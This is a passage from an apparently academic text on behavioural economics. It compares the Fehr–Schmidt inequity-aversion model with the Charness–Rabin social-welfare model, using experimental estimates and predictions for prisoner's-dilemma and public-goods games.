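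The criticism has some force for public goods. A proposer who offers half may have a β of 0.55 or 0.9, and the ultimatum game can't distinguish the two. Fehr and Schmidt settled on 0.6. At m = 0.4, a player with that value is indifferent about contributing even if everybody else contributes. He would never contribute if his β were 0.55, but at 0.8 he would contribute if the others did. Ultimatum games therefore can't show whether cooperation is possible at m = 0.4. The prediction that cooperation usually fails is much safer. If 60 percent of people have a β below 0.5, then 97 percent of groups of four contain at least one of them, and one is enough to prevent cooperation at any m up to 0.5.

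### Estimates of α and β

Other researchers have since estimated the two weights directly, and their estimates are a better basis for predictions than the 1999 distribution. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) collected 289 estimates from 40 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and computer science. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, they found a mean α of 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and a mean β of 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). Both means are positive, so the average person dislikes having less than others and also dislikes having more.

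But the average person doesn't dislike being ahead nearly enough to contribute to a typical public good. With β = 0.331, he contributes only if m exceeds about 0.67 and he expects almost everyone else to contribute. The table shows the largest share of free riders that different players would accept among the others.

| | m = 0.4 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = β = 0.8 | 12.5% | 19% | 34% |
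| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 0% | 6% | 22% |
| Average person (α = 0.467, β = 0.331) | Never contributes | Never contributes | 10% |

In a group of four, one free rider makes up 33 percent of the other players, so only the player in the first row would still contribute alongside one, and only at m = 0.75. If inequity aversion explains contributions at m = 0.4, the contributors must be a minority whose β is at least nearly twice the average and who expect to be among people like themselves.

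Adjusting for the possibility that journals favour certain results raises the mean β to 0.400 and lowers the mean α to 0.340, so the average person would still need an m of at least 0.6. The kind of task affects the estimates more. When participants chose between divisions of money, the unweighted mean of β was 0.31. When their earnings also depended on what others did, as in a public-goods game, it was 0.11, which would require an m of 0.89. The mean of α was higher in these games, at 0.63 compared with 0.12. Nunnari and Pozzi think that in games α also captures reciprocity, since a player who is behind may be angry about how the other player treated him.

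Three quarters of the estimates of β are no higher than 0.47, but most of them summarise a whole sample, and a sample with a low average can include a minority with a high β. To find out whether the people with a high β are the ones who contribute, researchers need to observe the same people in several games, as Blanco and co-authors did.

The estimates also cast doubt on the assumption that being behind hurts more than being ahead. Of the 140 pairs of estimates, 83 had an α no larger than β. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative. A person with a negative α is pleased when somebody richer gains more. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, whose 2019 study is among the 40 articles, sorted their participants into three types. In one set of their estimates, α was slightly negative for two types, which together made up 88 percent of the sample, and 0.437 for the third.

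People who don't mind being behind should find it easier to contribute alongside free riders, but they may still need a strong dislike of being ahead. With α = 0, m = 0.4 and one free rider among three others, a player contributes only if his β is at least 0.9, because giving a token costs him 0.6 and reduces his lead over only two of the other three players.

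## The Charness–Rabin model and its experiments

The evidence for inequity aversion comes largely from a few games, especially the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, objected that these games cannot show whether people dislike inequality, because several motives lead to the same choice. A responder who rejects 20 cents out of a dollar makes the two payoffs equal, but he also punishes a proposer who has just treated him badly. Retaliation and inequity aversion explain the rejection equally well, because the responder has no chance to reduce inequality when nobody has wronged him and no plausible way to hurt the proposer that would increase inequality.

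The prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem. In the earlier example with b = 30 and c = 10, cooperating with a cooperator makes the payoffs equal, but also raises the total from 20 to 40 cents and the lower payoff from −10 to 20. A player might care about any of the three. Charness and Rabin therefore designed simple games in which these motives lead to different choices, and a model that includes each motive as a special case.

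### The weights ρ and σ

In the two-person model, player B's utility is a weighted average of his own payoff and player A's:

- U = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × A's payoff, if B earns at least as much as A
- U = (1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × A's payoff, if B earns less than A

The parameter ρ is the weight B puts on A's payoff when B is ahead, and σ is the weight when B is behind. A third parameter, θ, changes both weights when A has misbehaved. Different ranges of ρ and σ describe different kinds of people.

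| Type of player | Weights | What B wants for A |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | ρ = σ = 0 | Doesn't care |
| Competitive | σ ≤ ρ < 0 | A lower payoff, whoever is ahead |
| Inequity-averse | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | A higher payoff if A is poorer, a lower one if A is richer |
| Social-welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | A higher payoff always, especially if A is poorer |

With two players, the Fehr–Schmidt model is the third row in different notation. Someone who is ahead has utility π − β × (his lead), which is the same as putting a weight of β on the other's payoff and 1 − β on his own. Therefore ρ = β, and by the same reasoning σ = −α. In both models, people who are ahead will give something up for people who are behind. The models differ in the sign of σ, which determines whether someone who is behind wants the richer person to have less or more.

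### Social welfare in a group

For larger groups, Charness and Rabin define social welfare as a mixture of the lowest payoff and the total payoff. A player's utility is

(1 − λ)π + λ[δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff],

where the lowest and total payoffs take in everyone, including the player himself. A player with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 cares no more about himself than about anyone else. If δ is 1, he judges social welfare only by how well the poorest person does. If δ is 0, he looks only at the total.

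With two players, this formula reduces to the weights ρ and σ. When B is ahead, A has the lowest payoff, and the formula becomes (1 − λδ) × own payoff + λ × A's payoff. When B is behind, the lowest payoff is his own, and it becomes own payoff + λ(1 − δ) × A's payoff. In both cases the two coefficients add up to 1 + λ(1 − δ). Dividing by that sum turns them into weights that add up to 1:

ρ = λ/(1 + λ(1 − δ)) and σ = λ(1 − δ)/(1 + λ(1 − δ)).

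If λ and δ are both 0.5, for example, ρ is 0.4 and σ is 0.2. The ratio σ/ρ equals 1 − δ, so it measures how much a person cares about the total payoff as opposed to the poorest person's payoff. Someone with a positive ρ and a σ of zero must have δ = 1, so he will help a poorer person but has no interest in raising the total for its own sake.

### The experiments

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants, who made 1,697 decisions. They tested 319 people at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona in late 1998 and 148 at Berkeley in early 1999, nearly all of them students. Each participant made two to eight choices, changing partners between them, and earned money from one or two outcomes drawn at random. A hundred units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley.

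In many of the games, B responded to a move by A, so reciprocity could affect B's choice. The clearest evidence on distributional preferences comes from seven dictator games in which B alone decided and had no move by A to reward or punish. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The last column follows from the utility function, and the second row pools two sessions of the same game.

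| Option 1 | Option 2 | B's who chose option 2 | B prefers option 2 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 69% of 26 | σ > 0 |
| (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 49% of 80 | σ > 0.07 |
| (800, 200) | (0, 0) | 0% of 36 | σ < −0.33 |
| (300, 600) | (700, 500) | 33% of 36 | 3ρ + 2σ > 1 |
| (200, 700) | (600, 600) | 73% of 22 | ρ > 0.2 |
| (0, 800) | (400, 400) | 22% of 32 | ρ > 0.5 |

In the first game, B can give A another 350 units at no cost to himself, but he will then have less than A. A selfish B is indifferent, so even a slight dislike of having less should lead him to keep the payoffs equal. Thirty-one percent of B players did so. Charness and Rabin call this the strongest evidence for inequity aversion in their data, although competitive people would make the same choice.

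In the second game, B can pay 25 units to put A 375 units ahead of him. Neither a selfish nor an inequity-averse person would do so, but about half the participants did.

The third game is an ultimatum game without a proposer, so B can accept a fifth of the money or destroy all of it, but nobody has made him an insulting offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, 70 percent of people have an α high enough to reject a fifth. None of the 36 participants rejected it. This result is not decisive, because even when A had first turned down an equal split, only about one in ten destroyed the money. People usually reject such offers much more often in ultimatum games, so something about these experiments seems to have discouraged rejection.

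In the last three games, participants start out ahead of A, a case in which the two theories agree. Most would give up 100 units so that A could gain 400 and end up equal with them, but only a third would make the same sacrifice if it left them behind A. Few would give away half of their 800 units. These choices suggest that most people had a ρ between 0.2 and 0.5, though different people played the different games.

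Two games in which only a third player, C, made a decision show what people want for others when their own money is not at stake. C's payoff was the same whatever C chose, and C didn't know what it was. Given the choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375) for A and B, 46 percent of 24 C's chose the equal payoffs. Given (400, 400) and (1200, 0), 82 percent of 22 did. Charness and Rabin conclude that people care about both the total and the minimum. But the first result is hard to fit into their model. Choosing (400, 400) over (750, 375) raises the lowest payoff by 25 and lowers the total by 325, so it requires a δ of at least 0.93. Some of these people may have liked equality between A and B, which neither model includes.

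In another three-person game, C knew her own payoff and her choice affected it. She chose between 575 for each player and a split of 900 for A, 300 for B and 600 for herself. Of the 24 participants in C's role, 54 percent gave up 25 units to choose the equal split. This contradicts the Bolton–Ockenfels model, which predicts that C takes the extra money because she gets exactly a third of the total either way. The Fehr–Schmidt model allows the sacrifice if α + β is above one sixth, and social-welfare preferences allow it if C cares enough about B, who gets only 300 in the unequal split.

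### How well the models fit

Charness and Rabin counted how many choices in the two-person dictator games each model could explain with some pair of weights in its range. They then counted only the choices where the model ruled out one of the two options.

| Model | Choices the model can explain, of 232 | Correct when it allows only one option |
|---|---|---|
| Social-welfare | 97% | 87% of 62 |
| Inequity aversion | 75% | 46% of 106 |
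| Self-interest | 68% | 64% of 206 |
| Competitive | 60% | 53% of 196 |

The 97 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because in most of these games either choice is consistent with some form of social-welfare preferences. The model rules out a choice in only two of them. It predicts that B will not hold A down to 400 when B could raise A to 750 at no cost, and that B will not destroy 1,000 units. Both predictions amount to people not hurting others for nothing, and only the eight participants who chose equal payoffs in the first game contradicted them. The 46 percent for inequity aversion comes entirely from the games in which B could let A get ahead. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that comparing models on any one set of games is somewhat arbitrary.

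Adding the games in which A moved first does not change the ranking much. Over all of B's choices, the social-welfare model was right 84 percent of the time when it made a single prediction, compared with 70 percent for self-interest and 64 percent for inequity aversion. B's took 47 percent of their chances to help A at a cost to themselves when this reduced inequality, and still took 35 percent when it increased inequality. They lowered A's payoff without gaining anything in 15 percent of the cases where this reduced inequality and 22 percent of those where it increased inequality. Charness and Rabin doubt that this last pattern would generalize.

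Charness and Rabin also estimated a single pair of weights from all 903 of B's choices in two-person games, assuming that everyone has the same preferences and makes mistakes, but fewer when they would lose more by them. Without reciprocity, they estimated ρ at 0.42 and σ at −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model in which B cares only about people who are behind him fitted the data as well as one with both weights. A model of simple altruism, with the same weight whether B is ahead or behind, fitted much worse.

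If σ is zero, δ is 1 and λ equals ρ. The average participant thus put a weight of about 0.42 on the welfare of a poorer person and none on the total payoff. Inequity aversion can explain rejected offers only if σ is large and negative, which these estimates contradict. But they also don't support the claim that people generally want to increase the total payoff.

Half the participants gave up 25 units to put A further ahead, even though the estimate of σ is near zero. Mistakes could account for much of this, because the sacrifice was so small. With σ at zero and the error rate that Charness and Rabin estimated, about 41 percent would choose (750, 375) by mistake. But mistakes alone should make people about as likely to give up money to lower the other person's payoff as to raise it. Charness and Rabin cite an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf in which 67 percent of 108 people took 600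 pesetas instead of 625 so that the other person would get 1,200 instead of 625. Only 12 percent took 600 instead of 625 to bring the other person down from 1,200 to 600. Many people therefore have a positive σ, and the average is near zero because others don't care about a richer person's payoff or want to lower it.

### Total payoff or equality

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, tested the same motives against each other in groups of three. Their 586 participants were students in introductory economics courses in Berlin. Each student chose one of three divisions of money, and the choice counted if the student later drew the role of person 2. In most versions, person 2's payoff was the same in all three divisions.

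When person 2 had a middle income and the division with the highest total was also the best for the poorest person, 84 percent chose it. When no division had both the highest total and the highest minimum, 40 percent chose the highest total and 37 percent the highest minimum. In another game the options were (16, 8, 5), (13, 8, 3) and (10, 8, 1), so person 2 always received 8 marks. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts the last, because α is at least as large as β and the gap to person 1 is smallest there. Only one of 30 students chose it, while 21 chose the first, which gave both other people the most. In a variant, person 2 earned 7 marks in the first division and 9 in the last, so self-interest also favoured the last, but 23 of 30 still chose the first.

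The choices of rich decision-makers support the same conclusion. Person 2 received 12 marks and could give the others 11 and 2, 8 and 3, or 5 and 4. Inequity aversion predicts the first division, since it minimises person 2's total lead over the others, but 53 percent chose the last, which gave the poorest person the most. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that concern for the total payoff, concern for the poorest and selfishness explained most of their data, and that inequity aversion added little.

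One of Charness and Rabin's games became central to the dispute. In it, Person 2 is the poorest whatever he chooses, so concern for the lowest payoff cannot affect his decision.

| | Division A | Division B | Division C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Person 2, who decides | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 21 | 19 |

A social-welfare player with any concern for the total must choose A, while an inequity-averse player chooses C. In Berlin, 60 percent chose A and 33 percent chose C. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) suspected that this result depended on who the participants were. Economics students have chosen a subject that teaches in the first semester that a higher total is desirable. Fehr and his co-authors repeated the game in Munich and Zurich with economics and business students and with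 other people.

| Participants | Number | Chose A, highest total | Chose C, most equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin | 30 | 60% | 33% |
| Economics and business students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 28% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% |

Participants from outside economics showed the reverse pattern, and a second game gave much the same result. The bank employees, who had no college education, behaved like the students of law and medicine. Women were about ten percentage points more likely than men to choose C, but political views made no difference. Fehr and Schmidt had reported in *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, an earlier reply to Engelmann and Strobel, that senior citizens and academics from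 various disciplines also valued equality more than the total.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt also criticized the statistical analysis. Engelmann and Strobel had estimated the preferences of an average participant, which do not describe the third who chose C. A minority of that size can change what everyone else does when people interact. The total payoff, person 2's own payoff and the two Fehr–Schmidt terms are also linearly dependent in these games, so one of them has to be left out of the regression. Engelmann and Strobel left out person 2's own payoff and found that neither Fehr–Schmidt term mattered. Mathias Erlei's reanalysis left out the β term instead, and then the total payoff no longer mattered. The choices in individual games are therefore better evidence than the regression.

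Fehr, Naef and Schmidt showed that economics students are unusual, but choosing division C does not prove inequity aversion. Moving from A to C takes 6 marks from the richest person and gives 2 to person 3, who is much poorer. Someone who cares more than three times as much about a mark for person 3 as about a mark for person 1 would choose C even if he did not mind that both are richer than he is. Charness and Rabin remark that it would be more realistic to give increasing weight to lower payoffs throughout the group than to count only the lowest one. Their simple formula leaves out this weighting, which would explain why so many people choose C.

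Concern for the total may also be weaker when people interact. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt had some economics students play an ultimatum game before making these choices. Among these students, the share choosing A was 15 percentage points lower in the game above and 25 points lower in the other one. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt suggest that people who have just faced an opponent feel less charitable, which would matter for social dilemmas, but they want other experiments to confirm the result.

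### The general population

A better test of inequity aversion is whether people will pay to lower a richer person's payoff when nobody gains from it. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, gave this choice to 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Each person made twelve decisions, choosing each time among seven ways to divide money with a stranger. Giving up money raised the stranger's payoff in some decisions and lowered it in others, at a price that varied between decisions.

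The researchers then used a computer algorithm to group people who had made similar choices. They didn't specify the kinds of preferences or the number of groups in advance, only how much the members of a group could differ. Three groups gave the best balance between simplicity and accuracy, and the same three appeared in all four datasets, collected in 2017 and 2020.

| Group | Pays to raise a poorer person's payoff | Pays to lower a richer person's payoff | Share of people |
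|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | Yes | Yes | 45–54% |
| Altruistic | Yes | No | 30–42% |
| Mostly selfish | No | No | 10–24% |

The altruistic group behaves as the Charness–Rabin model predicts, while the larger, inequity-averse group behaves as Fehr and Schmidt predicted. When the researchers allowed a fourth group, it either contained less than 2 percent of the sample or was a subdivision of the inequity-averse group. The shares were fairly stable over time. Among the 467 people who took part in both years, the inequity-averse share fell from 48 to 45 percent and the altruistic share from 42 to 39 percent, while the selfish share rose from 10 to 16 percent.

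The design could have inflated the first group. The equal division was always the middle one of the seven, so a person who kept choosing the middle out of indecision would look inequity-averse. Fehr, Epper and Senn partly answered this worry by predicting choices in further decisions that offered no equal division, where a strongly inequity-averse person should choose one end of the range to minimize the gap. With one pair of weights for each group, they predicted between 67 and 73 percent of choices exactly. They did clearly better than with one pair for everybody and about as well as with a separate pair for each person.

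The two sides of the original dispute have since come closer to agreement. In their joint review, Fehr and Charness conclude that a considerable majority of people are either inequity-averse or altruistic, and that a minority are mostly selfish.

Age and education may explain why Charness and Rabin found so little inequity aversion. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *The Missing Type*, compared 815 Swiss residents, apparently the same people as in the 2017 data, with 65 students from two universities in Zurich. Both groups made the same twelve kinds of decision.

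| | General population | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | 51% | None |
| Altruistic | 34% | 41% |
| Mostly selfish | 15% | 55% |
| Other | – | 5% |

Only one student chose equal payoffs most of the time, whether this raised or lowered the other person's payoff. If the students had resembled the general population, between 20 and 30 would have done so. In the general population, the average α was about three times as high among people over 65 as among those aged 18 to 25, and it was lower among people with a university education than among those with only compulsory schooling. The regression implies an average α of about −0.2 and a β of 0.26 for the students, compared with 0.43 and 1.04 for other people aged 18 to 25. In Charness and Rabin's notation, the average student had a ρ of 0.26 and a σ of 0.2 and was thus a social-welfare player, while the average young non-student was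 strongly inequity-averse.

Much of the support for division C may have come from sympathy for person 3 rather than from a dislike of being behind. In the Zurich experiments of Fehr, Naef and Schmidt, 56 percent of a separate group of 36 non-economics students chose C, which cost them nothing and helped person 3. Yet almost none of the Zurich students tested by Epper and colleagues would regularly pay to lower another person's payoff when nobody gained. The samples are small, however, and the tasks differed.

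A sample of 65 students from one city is not enough to establish how students in general behave. But if the difference is real, Charness and Rabin were largely right about the people they studied, and the many public-goods experiments with student participants have included unusually few people who would pay to reduce the payoff of someone richer.

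## What the Charness–Rabin model predicts in social dilemmas

Player B in Charness and Rabin's experiments chose between two divisions of money and knew what each choice would bring. A player in a simultaneous dilemma doesn't know this, because the outcome also depends on what the other player does. His choice therefore depends on his belief p that the other will cooperate, as well as on the weights ρ and σ. Players who choose at the same time haven't seen each other misbehave, so the simplest version of the model sets the reciprocity parameter θ to zero.

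### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A cooperates. If B cooperates too, both earn b − c, and B's utility is b − c whatever his weights. If B defects, he earns b and A earns −c. B is then ahead, so his utility is (1 − ρ)b − ρc = b − ρ(b + c). Cooperating gives him at least as much utility as defecting if ρ ≥ c/(b + c).

Now suppose that A defects. Defecting gives both players nothing. Cooperating gives B −c and A b, which puts B behind with a utility of −c + σ(b + c). He cooperates if σ ≥ c/(b + c), the same threshold as before. When he is unsure what A will do, he cooperates if

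pρ + (1 − p)σ ≥ c/(b + c).

The left-hand side is the average weight he expects to put on A's payoff. With b = 30 and c = 10, it must be at least one quarter.

Inequity aversion is the case where ρ = β and σ = −α, so the rule becomes pβ − (1 − p)α ≥ c/(b + c). An inequity-averse cooperator who meets a defector loses money and also dislikes ending up with less than the defector. To cooperate, he therefore needs to be more confident that the other player will cooperate than a social-welfare player with the same ρ would need to be.

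The table shows how confident two average people would have to be. One has the weights that Charness and Rabin estimated when they allowed for reciprocity, ρ = 0.424 and σ = 0.023. The other has the means from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, β = 0.331 and α = 0.467.

| b/c | Threshold c/(b + c) | Belief needed, Charness–Rabin estimates | Belief needed, average inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
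| 2 | 0.33 | 77% | Never cooperates |
| 3 | 0.25 | 57% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 36% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 17% | 70% |

Many people would be confident enough to meet the 57 percent requirement, but few would reach 90 percent. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked 150 Californian students to guess how many others would cooperate in six dilemmas, and the average guesses ranged from 48 to 62 percent. So under the Charness–Rabin estimates, cooperating at b/c = 3 is a reasonable choice for an average person with average beliefs, while under average inequity aversion only an unusual minority would cooperate. But the Charness–Rabin estimates also predict that people are very sensitive to b/c. Raising it from 2 to 5 cuts the required belief by more than half, whereas the comparison of American studies implied that cooperation would rise by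 only about four percentage points.

The parameters λ and δ show where conditional cooperation comes from. Whatever A does, B's cooperation costs him c and raises the total payoff by b − c. Its effect on the lowest payoff depends on A. If A cooperates, B's cooperation raises the lowest payoff from −c to b − c. If A defects, it lowers the lowest payoff from 0 to −c, because B himself becomes the poorest. Putting these changes into the utility function gives two conditions:

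- B cooperates with a cooperator if λ(b + δc) ≥ c.
- B cooperates with a defector if λ(1 − δ)b ≥ c.

With b/c = 3 and δ = 0.5, people with λ below 0.29 always defect, those with λ above 0.67 always cooperate, and those in between cooperate only with cooperators. The model thus produces free riders, conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators who differ only in how much they care about social welfare (λ).

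If δ is 0, the two conditions are identical, so a person who cares only about the total never makes his cooperation conditional. If δ is 1, a person never cooperates with a known defector. Conditional cooperation in this model comes entirely from concern for the lowest payoff, not from a wish to reward cooperators or punish defectors.

### The public-goods game

Contributing one more token costs a player 1 − m and raises the group's total by Nm − 1. Everyone receives the same amount from the pool, so the poorest member is always the highest contributor. If somebody else has contributed more than the player, his token raises that person's payoff, and thus the lowest payoff, by m. If nobody has, the player himself is the poorest after contributing, and his token lowers the lowest payoff by 1 − m. This again gives two conditions:

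- He contributes as much as the highest other contributor if λ[δ + (1 − δ)(N − 1)m] ≥ 1 − m.
- He contributes everything, whatever the others do, if λ(1 − δ)(N − 1)m ≥ 1 − m.

A player who meets neither condition contributes nothing. With N = 4, m = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, matching the highest contributor requires λ ≥ 0.55, and unconditional giving requires λ = 1. The table below gives the utility of a player with λ = 0.7 when each of the others contributes either all 20 tokens or none.

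| Others who contribute 20 | Utility if he contributes 20 | Utility if he contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| 0 | 37.4 | 41.0 |

The social-welfare player gains 3.4 by contributing, whether all three other players contribute or only one does. Free riders don't deter him, because his tokens still help the remaining contributor, who would otherwise be the poorest member of the group. An inequity-averse player contributes nothing if any of the other three free rides. If the others contribute 5, 10 and 20 tokens, the inequity-averse player with α = β = 0.8 contributes 5, and the social-welfare player contributes 20.

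The two models therefore differ greatly in how much cooperation they allow. In the Charness–Rabin model, two players who meet the matching condition can sustain contributions by themselves, since neither wants to give less than the other. Suppose that 40 percent of people meet it, the same share that Fehr and Schmidt thought would contribute at m = 0.5 if everyone else did. At least two such people would be present in 52 percent of random groups of four, but all four members would be willing contributors in only 2.6 percent. The Charness–Rabin model can therefore explain why contributors and free riders so often appear in the same group. It doesn't guarantee contributions, because universal free riding remains an equilibrium unless somebody gives unconditionally.

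But the model predicts too much cooperation. When people fill in a strategy-method table, most conditional cooperators give somewhat less than the others' average, rather than matching the highest contributor as the model predicts. The model also gives a player no reason to stop contributing after he discovers free riders, as long as one other person still contributes. Without reciprocity, it therefore has trouble explaining why contributions decline over repeated rounds.

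Charness and Rabin's estimates also imply that the average person would not contribute in many standard experiments. Their estimates of ρ and σ correspond to λ = 0.43 and δ = 0.95. In a group of four, someone with these parameters matches the highest contributor only if m is at least 0.55. As with inequity aversion, contributions at m = 0.4 must come from people with stronger social preferences than average.

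### Changing the payoffs

In a more general prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. By the same reasoning, a player cooperates with a cooperator if ρ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector if σ ≥ (P − S)/(T − S).

Schneider and Shields describe an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) that varied R from 3 to 6 while T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1. The ρ needed to cooperate with a cooperator falls from 0.67 to 0.17 over this range, and the observed cooperation rate rose from about 23 to 60 percent. The model correctly predicts that cooperation rises, but raising R also increases the gain from mutual cooperation and reduces the temptation to defect, so the experiment can't show which of these changes people responded to.

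The eight games of Gächter and colleagues separate them. R was always 500, while T, P and S varied. The table orders the games by how confident a person with Charness and Rabin's estimated weights would have to be that the other player would cooperate before cooperating themselves, and shows how many participants cooperated in each game.

| T | P | S | Belief needed | Students, all eight games | Online, all eight games | Online, one game each |
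|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 46% | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 53% | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 72% | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 73% | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 84% | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 94% | 28% | 42% | 53% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 99% | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | Never cooperates | 28% | 45% | 56% |

The two games that require the least confidence had the most cooperation in all three samples. The model may also explain why the risk of being exploited had no clear effect. Lowering S increases the loss from cooperating with a defector, but it also increases the harm that defecting does to a cooperator. For someone who cares about the poorer player, these effects largely cancel out. Gächter and colleagues' simpler explanation is that risk matters only to people who expect defection, and most of those people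 want to defect anyway.

The model explains the effect of temptation less well. It predicts that raising the temptation payoff T from 600 to 800 will greatly reduce cooperation. Among people who played all eight games, cooperation fell by about 9 percentage points for students and 11 for online workers. Among online workers who played only one game, raising T made no difference on average. Gächter and colleagues suspect that people notice temptation more when they see it change from game to game. But a person with fixed weights on the two payoffs should respond to it whether they play one game or eight.

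Individual choices were also less orderly than the model implies. At least once, about 31 percent of the students cooperated in a game with a high temptation to defect but defected in the matching game with a low one. Unless their beliefs about the other player had changed, these students were not applying fixed weights consistently.

The one finding that holds in every sample is that cooperation rises with R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the preliminary experiment of Gächter and colleagues, where 62 participants played 15 games with a wide range of payoffs, this gain was again the only one of the three incentives with a significant effect. The finding fits the Charness–Rabin model, but an inequity-averse person would also respond to this gain, since mutual cooperation gives both players the same amount.

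Schneider and Shields therefore compared a game in which mutual cooperation paid both players $4 with one in which it paid the row player $4 and the column player $6. The other payoffs were the same as in the experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini. Row players who expect the column player to cooperate should cooperate if 6ρ ≥ 3 in the equal game and if 6ρ + 2σ ≥ 3 in the unequal one. They should cooperate more in the unequal game if σ is positive, because their cooperation gives the column player $2 more than in the equal game, and less if σ is negative, as inequity aversion implies.

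They cooperated less, at 24 percent compared with 37 percent in the equal game. Their beliefs about the column players hardly differed between the games, at 48 and 51 percent, so pessimism is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Schneider and Shields concluded that inequity aversion best explained the results.

Their sequential games weaken this conclusion. Each participant also stated what he would do after learning that the other player had cooperated. Row players then cooperated 35 percent of the time in the unequal game and 37 percent in the equal one, which was not a significant difference. A dislike of earning less than the other player should have mattered at least as much here, because cooperating now guaranteed the unequal outcome. The combined results suggest that the average σ is near zero or slightly negative, roughly what Charness and Rabin estimated. The results do not support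 the idea that people sacrifice money to raise the total payoff.

A comparison of simple models supports the same conclusion. Schneider and Shields fitted four utility functions to all the choices, one purely selfish and three that each added a single motive besides money. The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the fit is better, was −1,102 for inequity aversion, −1,121 for concern for the lowest payoff, −1,399 for concern for the total and −1,694 for pure selfishness. When they allowed a mixture of types, removing the people who cared about the total barely changed the fit, but removing the inequity-averse people made it clearly worse. Of the motives in the Charness–Rabin model, only concern for the lowest payoff fitted the choices well in this experiment.

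The model has another difficulty when people can cooperate partially. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Capraro, Jordan and Rand, 2014) reports an experiment in which 308 online workers each had 10 cents and chose how much to transfer to a partner, who received between 2 and 10 times the amount. The multiplier corresponds to b/c. Of the workers, 22 percent transferred nothing, 19 percent half and 52 percent everything. When the multiplier was higher, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, as the model predicts, but the share who gave half did not change significantly.

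A social-welfare player could give half if he were certain that his partner would too. If he were unsure, his transfer should depend on the multiplier. If he has the Charness–Rabin weights and thinks every transfer from 0 to 10 cents is equally likely, he should give about 2 cents when the multiplier is 2, 4 cents when it is 3 and 8 cents when it is 10. When Capraro and colleagues asked those who gave half why they did so, 24 percent mentioned fairness, 15 percent said they expected half from their partner, and 22 percent said they were unsure what their partner would do. Many seem to have followed a rule of thumb, since giving half does not generally make the payoffs equal in this game.

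### Changing the size of the group

The model predicts that almost anybody who cares at all about the total payoff will give everything in a large group. When m is fixed, each contribution adds more to the total in a larger group because more people benefit from it. With m = δ = 0.5, unconditional giving requires a λ of 0.67 in a group of four but only 0.05 in a group of 40.

Even the very small concern for the total in Charness and Rabin's estimates would lead people to contribute in large enough groups. At m = 0.5, a person with the average weights they estimate gives nothing in a group of four, matches the highest contributor in a group of 40 and gives everything whatever the others do in a group of 44. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, by contrast, group size makes no difference if everyone else contributes, because a player needs a β of at least 1 − m to contribute in a group of any size.

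Barcelo and Capraro tested this in a one-shot game with 10 cents per person and m = 0.5. They excluded anyone who answered a comprehension question incorrectly. One of these questions asked which choice would earn the participant the most money.

| | Group of 4 (62 people) | Group of 40 (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 3.9 cents | 6.9 cents |
| Contributed everything | 31% | 61% |
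| Contributed nothing | 48% | 21% |

The increase is large and in the direction the Charness–Rabin model predicts, and the Fehr–Schmidt model doesn't predict it. Whether it is large enough depends on how many people have a λ close to zero. If δ is 0.5 for everyone, the Charness–Rabin model implies that the 21 percent who gave nothing are almost entirely selfish, which is possible. The 18 percent who gave part of their endowment in the group of 40 are harder to explain.

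Repeated games provide much weaker support. Barcelo and Capraro report that Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) found contributions rising slowly with group size. Weimann and co-authors (2012) later found no effect in large groups, and Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton found a negative effect in small groups. Together with the weak average effect in Zelmer's meta-analysis, these results suggest that the model usually predicts the right direction but greatly overestimates the size of the effect.

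The model exaggerates the effect of group size because it adds up everyone's payoffs. At m = 0.5, contributing a token raises the total payoff by 1 in a group of four and by 19 in a group of 40, but it raises the average payoff by 0.25 and 0.475. People who judge how well a group is doing by its average payoff would respond to group size far less than the model predicts.

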